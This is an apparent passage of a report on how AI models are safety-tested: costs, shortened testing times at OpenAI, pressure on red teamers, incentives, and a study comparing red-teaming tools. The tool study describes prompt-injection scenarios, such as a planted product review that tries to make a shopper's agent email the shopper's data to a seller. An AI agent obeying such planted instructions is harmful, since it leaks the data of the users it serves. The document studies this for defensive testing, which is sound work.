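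Hosting can add to the cost of testing. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) explains that the company charges by the minute for a dedicated server running a customer's fine-tuned model, even when the server is idle. A week of manual testing could therefore cost more in hosting than an automated test that finishes overnight.

Developers can save money by using fewer test questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shorter tests are less useful for security, because a test that ranks models correctly could still miss a rare failure, such as a leak that occurs once in 500 conversations.

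### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The newspaper's eight sources, all familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had previously allowed months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). These are insiders' accounts, and OpenAI has not published testing times that could confirm them.

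Part of the criticism concerned fine-tuned models. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune copies of its models to see whether they could be misused, for example to develop biological weapons. This requires special datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a biology result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for newer models.

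A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, earlier versions of a model still in training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it released, and that automation had made its testing faster. Both points are plausible. Automated tests can finish in hours, so a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests, but it leaves experts less time to investigate odd results.

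A few days later, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI did run such tests on gpt-oss that summer, before releasing its weights.

OpenAI says that by 2026 test results could delay a launch, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company hasn't said how many days testers get, so outsiders can't tell whether testers have as much time as they did before 2025.

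Outside testers often have to choose between time and accuracy. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. A nearly final version gives the most relevant results but may be available only shortly before launch. Testing an earlier checkpoint allows more time but may miss whatever the last round of training changed.

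Large trials with human participants take too long to repeat for every model. SecureBio thinks researchers might be able to run one a year.

Customers also face deadlines. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. Anyone who relies on one of these versions has three months to choose a replacement, adapt it and test it.

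### Who does the testing

Testers often have little power to delay a release. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, most of them at technology companies and universities. More than half had under a year's experience. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious flaw would be most expensive to fix.

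Some testers had felt pressure to find fewer flaws. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester found a way to pause the sensors that fed weather forecasting software. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw, and managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

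The researchers recruited people through social networks and personal contacts, and focused mainly on harmful content. Their interviews show how testing can go wrong inside an organisation, but not how often it does, and conditions may differ in other countries.

The interviews also partly show the divide between safety and security. Testers at outsourcing firms saw their role as imitating hackers looking for flaws in a system, while those employed by technology companies talked more about judging how the system and its users responded. A company that hires only one of these groups could easily test thoroughly for misuse and not at all for planted instructions, or the reverse.

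Surveys of security chiefs suggest that responsibility is often unclear. In a survey of 300 US security chiefs, 67% reported limited knowledge of how their organisation was using AI, and none claimed to see all of it. The Hacker News (2026) attributes this partly to different teams owning different systems. Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026) reports that half of those surveyed named a lack of internal expertise as a main barrier to securing AI. HackerOne's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* describes another survey, of 303 security leaders, in which almost all said they were running more AI systems than a year earlier, but fewer said they formally tested most of them.

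Pentera and HackerOne sell security testing, so they benefit when companies feel unprepared. Their surveys also cover AI systems in general and don't measure how many companies test fine-tuned models.

Biology expertise is especially hard for an ordinary company to obtain. Some of the tests SecureBio describes need specialists who question a model over many turns to find out whether it has rare knowledge. An insurer, for example, has no reason to employ a virologist, so it will have to rely on the starting model's developer for these tests. There is no good count of qualified testers, so the claim that they are scarce rests on argument and on the experience of people in the field.

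Experts may also need help from people who understand the product. One company in Ren and colleagues' study asked psychologists to advise on a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or annoying when a chatbot asked the questions. Even willing experts may have too little time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is based on 12 weeks that researchers spent with a university team building a teaching chatbot. The team had to balance rigour against limited time and resources.

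Testers outside industry also depend on services that may refuse to handle harmful text. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described such restrictions, as well as high costs and scores that changed between runs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect people who look for security flaws in good faith. It argues that AI companies should copy ordinary security testing, where the host and the testers agree in advance on goals, limits and reporting.

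### Between the provider and the customer

The company that developed the original model and the company that fine-tuned it may each expect the other to do the testing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that the original developer is unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt a model for every industry. The developer would have the same difficulty testing all those adaptations. The company that fine-tuned the model knows its industry but may not know how the model was trained to be safe, or which parts of that training were fragile.

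*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way for companies to test their own applications. It acknowledges that this could shift the burden of testing away from the developers of the most advanced models, and says that companies' tests should add to the original developer's tests, not replace them. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should test for a particular failure. For example, if an insurer's assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a letter, the cause might be the starting model, the fine-tuning data or the software around them.

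The problem gets worse each time a model passes to a new organisation. Han and Takahashi point out that organisations reuse public fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training, and must decide whether to use, block or repair them without full information about how they were made. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, makes a similar argument about quantization, which compresses a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually test the full version, and the result is assumed to hold for the compressed version that people use. A company could fine-tune a model, compress it and release it, relying on tests that someone else ran before either change.

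### Incentives to test less

A developer who decides how much to test has little financial reason to count harm to other people. Suppose a test costs *c*, the model has a serious fault with probability *q*, and the test would find that fault with probability *d*. If the fault would cost the developer *L*, the test pays for itself when

*qdL* > *c*

If the fault would also cost other people *H*, the test is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

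*qd*(*L* + *H*) > *c*

In an invented example, a test costs $5,000, the chance of a fault is 5%, and the test has a 60% chance of finding a fault if there is one. A fault that goes unfound would cost the developer $50,000 and other people $1 million. On average, the test saves the developer $1,500, which is less than it costs, but it saves the developer and other people $31,500 in total. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing the fault, which makes testing even less attractive to a developer who expects to find something just before the launch.

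Buyers could correct this by paying more for well-tested models, but only if they could recognise them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that people in the field don't agree on what red teaming should cover or how to judge it, which has led to concern that some of it is for show. If a customer can't distinguish a week of expert attacks from an afternoon with a free scanner, a developer who pays for the expert gets little in return. This is an economic argument, and there are no good measurements of how much buyers of fine-tuned models would pay for better tests.

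Regulators can create a similar problem if they punish only the worst offenders. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant with safety rules, because being the least compliant would attract attention and being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The engineer also thought, as an outsider, that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

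The Financial Times also mentioned competition in its account of OpenAI. A company that delays its model by a month bears all the losses from the delay, while a rival may win the customers. This pressure is hard to separate from other reasons for shorter tests, such as better automation.

Independent testing has the opposite problem, since most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Manifund's *Evaluating the safety, ethics, and values of quantized and finetuned open models* describes a project that would continuously test the modified versions of open models that people publish on Hugging Face. The researcher asked for $5,000 to $12,000, mostly for hardware, with nothing for salary. The listing showed no bids, although an earlier grant had provided $2,000 for related work. One unfunded proposal proves little, but the request was small and many companies could use the results.

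### Incentives to test more

Business customers can refuse to buy a product without evidence that it was tested. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes testing software, and said that businesses using AI agents need to find risks before deployment and keep records for oversight. OpenAI sells agents to those businesses, so it has an interest in describing the market this way, but it is also acting on that view by buying Promptfoo.

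A distributor can have the same effect. One of Ren and colleagues' testers worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put a lot of pressure on the company because a rejected app would have been harder to ignore than a hidden weakness.

Insurance and liability could help by making developers pay for more of the harm to others. In the invented example, a law making the developer pay for a fifth of the outside harm would raise its expected saving from $1,500 to $7,500, which is more than the test costs. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging less to cover a model with good test results. Both approaches depend on tracing the harm to the model, which would be difficult if, say, a customer's data had leaked months earlier. There is little published evidence on whether insurers ask for adversarial tests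 of fine-tuned models.

Concern for its reputation may lead a company to test more but also to publish fewer of its results. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face incident, but Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on companies' reluctance to publish red-teaming results that might embarrass them.

### Free tools and the end of OpenAI's Evals

Free software has made common tests much cheaper to set up, because developers no longer have to write hundreds of attacks or a program to send them. Garak and Promptfoo, for example, are both open source, and Promptfoo can test complete applications as well as models.

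OpenAI stopped customers from changing their existing tests on its Evals platform on 31 October, a month before the platform's scheduled shutdown. OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo as the replacement, but moving the tests takes some work because not every type can be exported in a form that Promptfoo can run, according to a reply in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

The change could lead to more adversarial testing, because Promptfoo includes red-teaming tools. But OpenAI is also buying the tool it recommends for testing its own models. Promptfoo says it will keep maintaining the open-source version and supporting models from other companies. Anyone can inspect open-source code, which makes it harder to quietly weaken a test, but OpenAI could still influence which tests the developers work on next.

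Free tools help only if people trust and use them. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Those interviews are from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have improved since.

### Whether cheap tools widen coverage

The best measured evidence suggests that different tools mostly find the same weaknesses. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared Promptfoo with three other tools, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, on ten open-source applications that use agents. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a rule the agent should follow and a goal for the attacker. In one, a seller posts a product review meant to make a shopper's agent email the shopper's data to the seller. A separate program checked records such as sent emails to see whether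 each attack worked.

Each tool tried each scenario three times and succeeded in 21% to 25% of its runs. The table counts a scenario if at least one run succeeded.

| Tools used | Scenarios with a successful attack, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| DeepTeam | 12 |
| Promptfoo | 14 |
| PyRIT | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 15 |
| PyRIT and Dreadnode | 17 |
| PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo | 18 |
| All four | 18 |

All four tools succeeded in the same 12 scenarios. Adding Dreadnode to PyRIT gained two more, Promptfoo gained one, and DeepTeam gained none.

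Even these small gains may be partly luck. In each of four scenarios, only one tool succeeded, and in only one of its three attempts. If every tool had a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a scenario, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would be 72%, and that success would often look like a strength of one tool. Running the same tool more times might have worked as well as adding another.

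No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the bank, the smart home or the software for managing computer clusters. The agents may have resisted the attacks, or the attacks may have been too weak. The tools had only one try per run when they had to plant an instruction in something the agent would read, compared with up to ten turns when they could talk to the agent directly.

The tests took little effort to run but more to prepare. The average run lasted between one and about two minutes, depending on the tool, so even the slowest tool could finish all its runs in around five hours, excluding the time to reset the applications. To prepare the tests, the researchers had to connect one application to a simulated trading service and another to an imitation of Gmail, and write a way to check the outcome of every scenario.

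The researchers also gave each tool its goal, so the study measured how well the tools attack, not whether they could identify the right things to attack. An insurer that downloads a free scanner still has to write tests for its own access rules and build a safe copy of its system to run them on. For a developer who already uses one good tool, that work would probably extend coverage more than installing a second.
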